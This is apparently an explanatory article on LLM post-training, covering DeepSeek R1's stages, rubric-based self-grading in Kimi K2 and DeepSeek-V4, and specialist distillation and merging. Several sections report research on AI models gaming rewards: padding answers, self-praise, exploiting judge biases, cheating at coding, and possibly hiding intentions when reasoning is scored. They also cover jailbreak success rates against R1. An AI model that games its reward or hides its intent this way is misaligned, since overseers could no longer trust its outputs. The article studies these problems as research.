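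GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it needs fewer computing resources. In DeepSeek's own comparison on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1, the model it meant people to use, by alternating SFT with reinforcement learning.

1. Cold-start SFT. R1-Zero generated reasoning for thousands of prompts, and the team kept the rollouts that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same manner, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on a set of a few thousand examples.
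2. Reasoning reinforcement learning. This used the same rules as R1-Zero's training, on about 26,000 maths, 17,000 coding, 22,000 science and 15,000 logic questions. A further reward equalled the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.
3. Rejection-sampled SFT. The model from the second stage wrote several responses per prompt, and the team kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. Where no rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference. The team added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and the like, many from DeepSeek-V3's own SFT data, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on the whole set.
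4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of prompts. Rules still scored the reasoning tasks, and learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

The third stage's examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. The benchmark scores show what each stage contributed. One of the benchmarks, IFEval, tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
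|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold-start SFT | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reasoning reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Rejection-sampled SFT | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The cold start made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics, and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks then recovered most of the loss. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding the use of a single language kept the language consistent and left mathematics about the same, but made coding slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted this to make the reasoning readable.

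All this was cheap by the standards of large models. DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero, creating the SFT data and training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours in total, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the training of the base model.

### What a checker can't see

For the tasks it covers, a checkable reward replaces the learned reward model and so removes the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured. A program that compares the final answer with the correct one does not reward length or a confident tone, and its result stays valid however far the policy drifts. DeepSeek could therefore train for thousands of steps without collecting new human comparisons.

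But the checker scores only the final answer. A rollout that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets the same +1.73 as one with a sound argument. DeepSeek's science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a random guess would be right between an eighth and a quarter of the time. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine. The reward doesn't measure honesty, tone or harm to other people, so training will change them in whatever direction correlates with correct answers.

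The check can also be wrong. The websites where DeepSeek got its programming problems don't publish their test cases, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. The team kept tests that correct solutions passed and that caught known faulty ones. This is a sensible filter, but its quality depends on the faulty solutions in the collection. Lambert and colleagues had already seen policies over-optimise for the instruction-following checks in Tülu 3, and later models learned to cheat at coding tasks in more worrying ways.

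### Preference rewards in the last 400 steps

The last stage of R1's training ran for 1,700 steps, and the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness applied only in the final 400. Guo and colleagues explain that DeepSeek kept this part short because more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. In one of their runs, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern with synthetic rewards, and here it appeared in a production pipeline.

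*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated to cover R1, explains the order differently. It says that preference rewards become feasible only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid. The two explanations are compatible, but DeepSeek has evidence for its own.

Few of the preferences came directly from people. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of responses, four times per pair and in random order, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The instructions for these comparisons came from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a model as judge. R1's Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the last stage, and part of that gain may reflect training towards this style of judging. However, R1 also shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from anonymous models, a week after its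 release, in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. This model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scored only the final summary. OpenAI had chosen not to score the reasoning for safety in o1's reinforcement learning. Scoring it can catch harmful material that users will read, but risks teaching the model to hide bad intentions.

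### Safety with and without the filter

The safety reward is the only component DeepSeek describes as meant to make R1 harmless, and it was added at the end of training. The SFT data from DeepSeek-V3 may have included refusals, but the published description doesn't mention any.

DeepSeek tested the result with 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, covering topics such as discrimination, crime and self-harm. It then combined such questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek reports results for its own models with and without what it calls a risk control system. The system matches the user's message against a list of keywords, sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3 with a list of 11 safety standards, and withdraws any response that breaks one of them.

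| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
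| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

DeepSeek calls R1's inherent safety moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions but not for jailbreaks, to which R1 gave unsafe responses 86% of the time and GPT-4o 30% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to R1, because the figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models include any external filters those companies use. DeepSeek-V3 without its filter is a better comparison. It has the same base model as R1, and its unsafe rate under jailbreaks was less than half of R1's. So R1's post-training left it easier to jailbreak than V3's conventional post-training did, though these tests can't separate the effect of stronger reasoning from that of less safety training.

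With the filter, R1 was among the safest systems in the table, but it also refused far more often. The filter runs on DeepSeek's servers and isn't part of the model, so anyone who downloads R1 gets the model in the first row unless they build a filter themselves, as DeepSeek recommends.

On six public safety tests, R1 averaged 85.9% without the filter and 95.0% with it. Nearly all of the difference came from HarmBench, where R1 scored 35.0% without the filter. DeepSeek attributes that score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of a famous song.

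### How later recipes dropped the KL penalty

R1 changed how other laboratories trained their models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who calls it "quite influential". Many teams that adopted GRPO soon removed the KL penalty, which DeepSeek had already made very weak.

In March 2025, *DAPO* (2025) introduced a variant of GRPO without a KL term. It also fixes the problem of groups in which every rollout has the same reward. If a policy solves a question 90% of the time, all eight rollouts will be correct in 43% of groups, and the computation used for those groups is wasted. DAPO samples extra questions and keeps only those with at least one right and one wrong answer. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports that a refined version made training about 53% more efficient.

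Another change raises the upper clipping limit. With a limit of 1.2 on the ratio, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one update, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. A higher limit lets unlikely tokens rise further. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that this is meant to encourage exploration.

The Allen Institute's models show how quickly opinion on the penalty changed. Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model used a β of 0.05. For the institute's next models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports trying values from 0.03 to 0.1 and choosing 0.07 for one model and 0.1 for another. *Olmo 3* (December 2025) removes the penalty, calls this common practice, and gives two reasons: removal allows less restricted updates, and it did not lead to over-optimisation or unstable training. Olmo 3 also adopted DAPO's higher clipping limit and stopped dividing the advantage by the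 standard deviation. In the example with two correct rollouts out of eight, the advantages would then be +0.75 and −0.25.

*LORE* (2025), which describes a model for judging search results, argues that after enough SFT the model has already settled into a format and a way of reasoning, so a KL penalty would mostly keep it from finding better reasoning. InstructGPT, by contrast, used the penalty to keep the policy close to its SFT model.

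The case for removing the KL penalty is fairly strong for checkable tasks. The penalty originally had two purposes. One was to keep responses where the reward model's scores are meaningful, which is unnecessary when a program checks the answers. The other was to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, which a checker does not prevent. A checker also does not protect abilities and habits that the reward ignores. Lambert and colleagues saw average scores fall as the KL divergence grew, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without the penalty a policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output. Olmo 3's good scores and stable training count against the worst version of this worry, but they are weak evidence about behaviour that nobody tested.

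A team can drop the KL penalty and still measure how far the policy drifts from the reference model. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026), on a model that interprets images and video, reports that the KL divergence stayed below 0.3 over 150 training steps without the penalty. That is reassuring for a short run, but R1-Zero's run was about 70 times as long. DeepSeek also repeatedly updated its reference model, so even a low KL divergence late in that run would not have shown how far the policy had moved from the base model.

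## Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4: models that grade their own open-ended answers

DeepSeek used preference reward models to score R1 only in the last 400 steps of training, because longer use risked reward hacking. No program can check whether a eulogy is moving or whether advice suits the person who asked for it, so a lab that wants to train on such tasks for longer needs another source of reward. Many labs now use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a model uses to grade a response. A rubric often applies to a single prompt, unlike the general principles in Anthropic's 2022 constitution, which applied to all conversations.

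Some model still has to apply the rubric. Two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) and DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026), graded their own answers during training.

### Kimi K2's critic

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes one model in two roles. As the actor, K2 writes several responses to a prompt. As the critic, it compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them, and the ranking supplies the reward. The critic works with these rubrics:

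- Core rubrics describe what Moonshot wants in every conversation: clear and relevant answers, natural dialogue, and an objective tone without flattery.
- Prescriptive rubrics are there to prevent reward hacking. A response must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good response.
- Human-annotated rubrics come from Moonshot's data team, which writes them for particular kinds of instruction.

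Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory, but K2 may weigh any other rubric against its "internal priors". As a result, someone who has read all the rubrics still can't say exactly why K2 received a given reward.

K2 first learned to act as a critic during SFT, from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with the policy's latest rollouts on tasks that a program can check. The results of those checks can correct the critic when it prefers a wrong solution. Moonshot expects the improved judgement to carry over to tasks that a program can't check. The continued updates are also meant to keep the critic in step with the policy.

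Moonshot admits that its rubrics may lead K2 to overstate its certainty where a cautious answer would be better. The prescriptive rules, written to stop one kind of reward hacking, penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong" along with self-praise, and the clarity rubric rewards a single definite answer.

In July 2025, Chatbot Arena voters ranked K2 first among open models and fifth overall, based on more than 3,000 votes. So training with the critic did not move K2 far from what voters like, but the ranking reflects the whole pipeline and doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

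### DeepSeek-V4's generative reward model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops scalar reward models, the kind InstructGPT used. For tasks that are hard to verify, the team prepares prompts with rubrics, and the policy itself acts as a generative reward model that grades the rollouts. Reinforcement learning trains its judging and its answering together. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models, then merged them by distillation.

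DeepSeek argues that the model's reasoning ability improves its judging, which results in "highly robust scoring", and that the method needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". DeepSeek doesn't provide measurements to support the robustness claim, say how many annotations it used, or explain how it rewards good judging, though it probably rewards agreement with the annotators.

### One prompt through the loop

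Neither company publishes a formula for turning verdicts into rewards. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common one:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, which is negative if the criterion describes something a response should avoid, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The following invented example uses this formula with GRPO.

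1. Prompt. A user writes that her father is 84, has had two small accidents this year and won't discuss giving up driving. She asks how to raise it. A person is involved here if the prompt comes from a real conversation, but a model may have written it.
2. Rubric. A member of the data team writes four criteria and their weights. A model can do this too, in which case a person may only have written its instructions.
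3. Rollouts. The policy writes four responses. No person is involved.
4. Grades. The same model reads each response with the rubric and gives a verdict on every criterion. No person reads the responses, but human preference data or annotations helped to teach the model to judge.
5. Update. The training program computes the advantages and makes the better responses more likely. No person is involved.

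| Response | Suggests opening words (+3) | Suggests a driving assessment (+3) | Plans other transport (+2) | Advises hiding the keys (−2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 | +1.30 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.8 | +0.56 |
| C | No | Yes | No | No | 0.5 | −0.56 |
| D | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | −1.30 |

Now suppose response C says the father should "stay in touch with friends", and the judge mistakenly counts this as a plan for transport without anyone noticing. C's reward rises to 0.7, the new average, so its advantage becomes zero and training no longer discourages it.

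K2 uses a different update. Its training minimises

$$\Big(r - \bar r - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\tau$ sets how cautious the update is. The loss is zero when the log ratio equals $(r - \bar r)/\tau$. Response A scored 0.35 above the average, so with a $\tau$ of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the target is a log ratio of 0.7, or about twice the old probability. The reference $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the previous policy, so this term slows each update without tying K2 to its SFT model. Moonshot also mixes hand-selected examples into the objective to prevent forgetting, much as InstructGPT mixed in pretraining text.

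### NVIDIA's separate judge

NVIDIA also uses a generative reward model, but keeps it separate from the policy and releases it. The version used for Nemotron 3 Super came out in March 2026, according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), a copy of NVIDIA's model card. It is a fine-tuned Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It takes a conversation and two responses, analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of each response, and then gives two helpfulness scores and a ranking, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The June version, for Nemotron 3 Ultra, can also judge by user-supplied principles, according to the card FriendliAI (2026) reposted.

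Nemotron-Cascade 2's training compared every pair of responses, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 rollouts. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a method that needs fewer comparisons because it compares each rollout only with one fixed response from Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. The judge now scores each rubric separately, and the reward uses the mean of these scores instead of an overall score.

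NVIDIA's judge reads the final answer but not the reasoning before it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the reasoning grew rapidly during training, since nothing in the reward discouraged length. The team added a bonus for responses shorter than others in the same group, and a further bonus for the shortest if its quality score was high enough.

### Policies that learn to satisfy the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested how reliable such rewards are. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the same responses. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

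| Judge in training | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Performance on HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The judges passed two-part criteria when the response met only one part, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted responses that covered the right topic without making the required statement. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

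DeepSeek's claim of robustness is therefore plausible in one respect, since a strong judge can keep its error rate from growing. But Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem that better judging did not solve. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubrics, but preferred the model from before the training on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a 7-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

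The content of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The rubrics in this experiment came from an automated collection, and Moonshot's or DeepSeek's may be better balanced. Moonshot's core rubrics do include conciseness as a criterion.

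Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to see whether a policy would exploit them. Each of the four biases added 0.5 to the reward if a response contained a certain feature: particular words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each bias on two datasets with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It usually found a bias sooner if good answers already tended to have the favoured feature.

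Training with the unbiased judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Moonshot's ban on responses that explain their own merits therefore looks well chosen, but it only covers a bias that Moonshot already knew about.

### Judges that favour their own output

Another weakness of self-grading is that a model may favor its own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge their own and one another's responses on criteria that a program could also check, such as whether a text contains commas. They then measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met.

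On coding problems, most judges passed failed answers more often when the answers were their own. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answer as an unrelated model's, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On the instruction-following test, the bias was smaller and statistically clear for only two judges. Comparing responses in pairs, as K2's critic does, produced a significantly stronger bias than checking criteria one by one. More reasoning did not reduce the bias on the instruction-following test, which counts against DeepSeek's argument that reasoning makes self-judging robust.

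Part of this bias should cancel out in training. All the rollouts in a group come from the same policy, so a judge that adds 0.1 to everything the policy writes also raises the average by 0.1 and leaves every advantage unchanged. The harm comes from errors that appear in only some rollouts. If a model has learned a false claim about a drug, it will sometimes write that claim and, as judge, miss the error, which a different model might have caught.

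### Traits that pass through the scores

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) tests whether a judge can pass on a preference unrelated to the task. The students, two small models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14. The judge was a copy of the student that had been instructed or fine-tuned to favor one animal. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to the text. The student trained for 80 steps of GRPO, using only its own lists and these scores.

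The researchers paired each run with another whose judge liked a different animal, and measured whether the two students' preferences had moved apart in the direction of their judges' preferences. They tested 48 settings, combining two student models, two ways of building the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two settings failed a check on the validity of the lists. The preference passed to the student in 17 of the remaining 46, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. When the researchers removed the difference between the two judges' scores in two settings but kept the rest of the reward, the transfer disappeared.

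The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' answers when asked to choose showed little sign of change. The researchers then tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. In three of the 12 settings, this moved the choices implied by the student's probabilities towards the judge's preference, by up to one percentage point. In two settings, including one of those three, the student's underlying preference had moved away from the judge's by the end of training.

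The transfer depended on the judge being close to the student. Judges from another model family produced no detectable transfer in any setting, and neither did larger judges with 8 billion parameters in the 16 combinations tested. K2 and DeepSeek-V4 use the closest judge possible, the policy itself. But a policy that grades itself has no separate personality to pick up, so the more likely danger is that it reinforces its existing habits. A log-probability also carries much finer detail than a rubric verdict. K2's use of rankings may offer little protection, though, since replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference in the two settings tested.

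### Checkable tasks, spot checks and separate judges

Moonshot tries to keep the critic from drifting by continually correcting it on tasks with known answers. This should catch a decline in how well it judges logic or code, but it is less clear why learning to spot a wrong proof would help it judge tact. Moonshot reports improvements in creative writing and similar areas but doesn't isolate the critic's contribution. GPT-5's leniency towards its own code also shows that a model can judge checkable tasks very accurately and still favor its own work.

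Human spot checks can find problems that every model in the loop shares, but they work best for common faults. If one response in a hundred has a fault, a person must read about 300 random responses for a 95% chance of seeing it, and must also recognise it. A reader would quickly notice the long, padded answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, but might miss the false medical claims.

They also propose a warning signal that takes little compute and needs no outside judge. The signal is the gap between the probabilities the policy gives a response with and without the rubric in its instructions. The gap narrows while the policy is learning the rubric's criteria. In their weak-judge runs, it stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward was still rising.

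A separate judge from another model family is less likely to share the policy's blind spots, and on present evidence it blocks the subliminal transmission of traits. Using several judges also helps. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The drawbacks are the cost and the risk that a fixed judge becomes outdated as the policy changes. Meta addressed the second problem with weekly comparisons for Llama 2. NVIDIA trained a new variant of its judge for the October models and collected new preference data.

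Changing the judge can't fix a rubric with missing criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric's criteria at each training step to keep the policy from tailoring its answers to a fixed list. This raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and 7% on a test of research questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead fixes faults in the rubrics before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more criteria for what a response should avoid, to address the imbalance they found, but they have not yet tested this.

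## MiMo, DeepSeek-V4 and K2-Horizon: specialist models merged into one

By 2026, laboratories could reward mathematics with an answer checker, code with unit tests, and advice or creative writing with rubrics. They still wanted one model that did all of these well, but training a single policy on everything proved difficult. The main structural change of that year was that many laboratories began to train a separate specialist for each domain and then combine the specialists into one model.

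MiMo-V2-Flash (January), DeepSeek-V4 (April) and Nemotron 3 Ultra (June) merge specialist models into one by distillation, with the specialists as teachers. K2-Horizon (November) combines its specialists' parameters directly.

### Why one long training run loses skills

A laboratory that trains one policy can teach the domains one after another or mix them together. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tried the first approach, training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction following, then maths, then software engineering. Maths accuracy fell during the software stage, and the final model kept only 57% of the improvement that a specialist maths model had achieved.

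Mixing domains in reinforcement learning causes a different problem because each added domain shrinks the others' share of every batch. As NVIDIA added domains, this diluted the learning signal for each one and made the mix harder to balance. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a see-saw, in which improving one skill makes others worse.

Training specialists separately is also easier to organise. Each team can choose its own rewards and settings, and if a run fails, only that team has to start again. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties.

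### How a student learns from several teachers

On-policy distillation trains a student to match a teacher's token probabilities on text the student itself has written. With several teachers, a training step usually goes like this:

1. The training program draws a prompt from one domain, such as mathematics, and selects the specialist for that domain as the teacher.
2. The student writes a rollout.
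3. The teacher processes the rollout and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. It doesn't write anything itself.
4. The program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

A laboratory could instead fine-tune the student on rollouts from the specialists, as in ordinary SFT. The student would then train only on text from better models, so its training would not cover the situations that follow its own mistakes. On-policy distillation covers those situations because the teacher scores the student's own text, including the mistakes.

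*DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss, which training minimises, as a weighted sum over the $N$ teachers:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is a teacher and $w_i$ is that teacher's weight. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point in a rollout. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

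$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

If the student's probabilities move to 0.8 and 0.2, this falls to about 0.04. Researchers call this quantity the reverse KL divergence, because it averages over the student's probabilities and not the teacher's. It penalises the student heavily for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. The penalty is much smaller if the student settles on one of several answers to which the teacher gives reasonable probability.

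A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so comparing all of them at every position takes a lot of memory and communication. MiMo and Nemotron use only the token the student wrote, and its advantage is the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the student's. In the example, the first token would get +0.59 and the second −1.61, which averages to −0.51 over the student's choices. DeepSeek compares the whole vocabulary because it considers the single-token estimate too noisy. NVIDIA tried matching more of the distribution, but this brought no improvement and made results worse on some agent tests.

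Either version gives the student far more feedback than GRPO, which assigns one advantage to a whole rollout. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the student reached the level of the software specialist after about 30,000 software rollouts, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain to get close. But training the specialist had already taken about 150,000 rollouts, so the whole process didn't use fewer rollouts.

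This kind of divergence, which InstructGPT used only as a penalty, is the main objective here. Minimizing it brings the student closer to a different model in each domain.

### From MiMo to Kimi K3

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, was the student of specialist models in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. On some tests, none of these specialists was a better teacher than the student model itself.

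Distillation raised the student's mathematics score on AIME 2025 from 89.3% to 94.1%, slightly above the specialist's 93.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the student rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to the specialist's 74.2%. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, but its results include exceptions. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the student closed only 2.9 points of a 9.2-point gap with its teacher. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, although the teacher listed for that test was an earlier version of the student.

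DeepSeek distilled more than ten teacher models into DeepSeek-V4. This distillation entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used to train the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2.

NVIDIA kept the mixed stage and added two rounds of distillation after it. After the first round, it used the improved student as the starting point for new teachers in chat, coding, software engineering, tool use and office work. It reused other teachers, such as the one for search, in the second round.

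| Test of Nemotron 3 Ultra | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| OmniScience (avoiding made-up answers) | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

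Most of the gain came in the first round, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam barely changed. NVIDIA explains that the reasoning teacher had learned from many DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student had never seen. The student seldom wrote reasoning of that kind, so the teacher had few chances to reinforce it. On this account, distillation works best when the student can already produce the right behaviour and needs to do it more often.

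A brief warm-up helped with agent tasks. NVIDIA first fine-tuned the student lightly on data like the teachers' own, so that its rollouts would more closely resemble that data. The student scored 46.7 on GDPval with the warm-up and 35.3 without it.

The approach has spread widely. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3 and GLM-5 among the models that use it, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists with no other training objective.

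A student can also forget things that no specialist covers. NVIDIA used a copy of the student from before distillation as the teacher for those areas. Xiaomi did something similar for MiMo-V2.5, using a frozen copy of the student that *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) calls an "anti-drift anchor". These copies are the nearest equivalent to InstructGPT's fixed reference model, but they apply only to some prompts.

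### Distillation against the alternatives

Ma and colleagues compared several ways of combining skills, all starting from the same fine-tuned Qwen model. The last column gives the share of the specialists' improvement that the combined model achieved, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | AIME 2026 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
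| Starting model | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| One domain after another | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |
| SFT on specialists' rollouts | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Averaging parameters | 59.6 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 33% |
| Adding up parameter changes | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 86% |
| On-policy distillation | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

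Distillation came first overall and was the most even across domains, but its lead over mixed reinforcement learning is small. The 1.6-point gap on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 8 of 500 tasks, each attempted once. Several of the researchers also work at Xiaomi, which developed the method.

SFT may match on-policy distillation when it is tuned well. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that it did so in another project's setup, after a search for good settings and with rejection-sampled data. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that specialists with the same base model may not need distillation training, because one can calculate each layer's combined parameters from a few hundred of the specialists' answers.

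The choice of teacher mattered more than these differences. When Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen model, the student's score on AIME 2026 dropped to 51.6%, below where it had started. With a loss computed over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score was 0.4%. The larger model's probabilities were too far from the student's, with an initial divergence of about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the original specialist.

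So teachers should be closely related to the student, which is also the condition for subliminal learning. None of these experiments tested whether the specialists passed on unrelated traits along with their skills.

### K2-Horizon: merging the parameters

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The team used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to train five specialists from the largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions. They also trained the instruction-following specialist to say when it didn't know the answer. On answerable questions, it received a reward of 1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.25 for saying it didn't know, so guessing raised the expected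 reward only if the guess had more than a one-in-four chance of being right.

The team then merged the five sets of parameters, which took a few minutes. Their method averages each parameter's change only over the specialists in which it changed, because averaging over all five would weaken whatever only one specialist had learned. If a parameter rose by 0.03 in the search specialist and stayed the same in the others, the merged change is 0.03, whereas a plain average would be 0.006. If it changed in two specialists, by +0.03 and −0.01, the merged change is +0.01.

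This rule covers most of the model. The remaining matrices, which process every token, change in all five specialists. The team split each of these matrices into a set of directions and the strength of each direction, then kept the original strengths and combined the specialists' changes in direction. Those changes were small, with a median angle between 1.6 and 3.8 degrees depending on the specialist, which is probably why they could be combined without much interference.

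After merging, the team looked for remaining weaknesses and ran SFT on 330 billion tokens, nearly five times as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra's two SFT stages could hold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 wrote most of this data. The team did not check the examples in the first 280 billion tokens for correctness, and it reused the correct ones for the last 50 billion.

| Test | Base | Specialist | Merged | After SFT |
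|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
| τ³-Banking (tool use) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | – |
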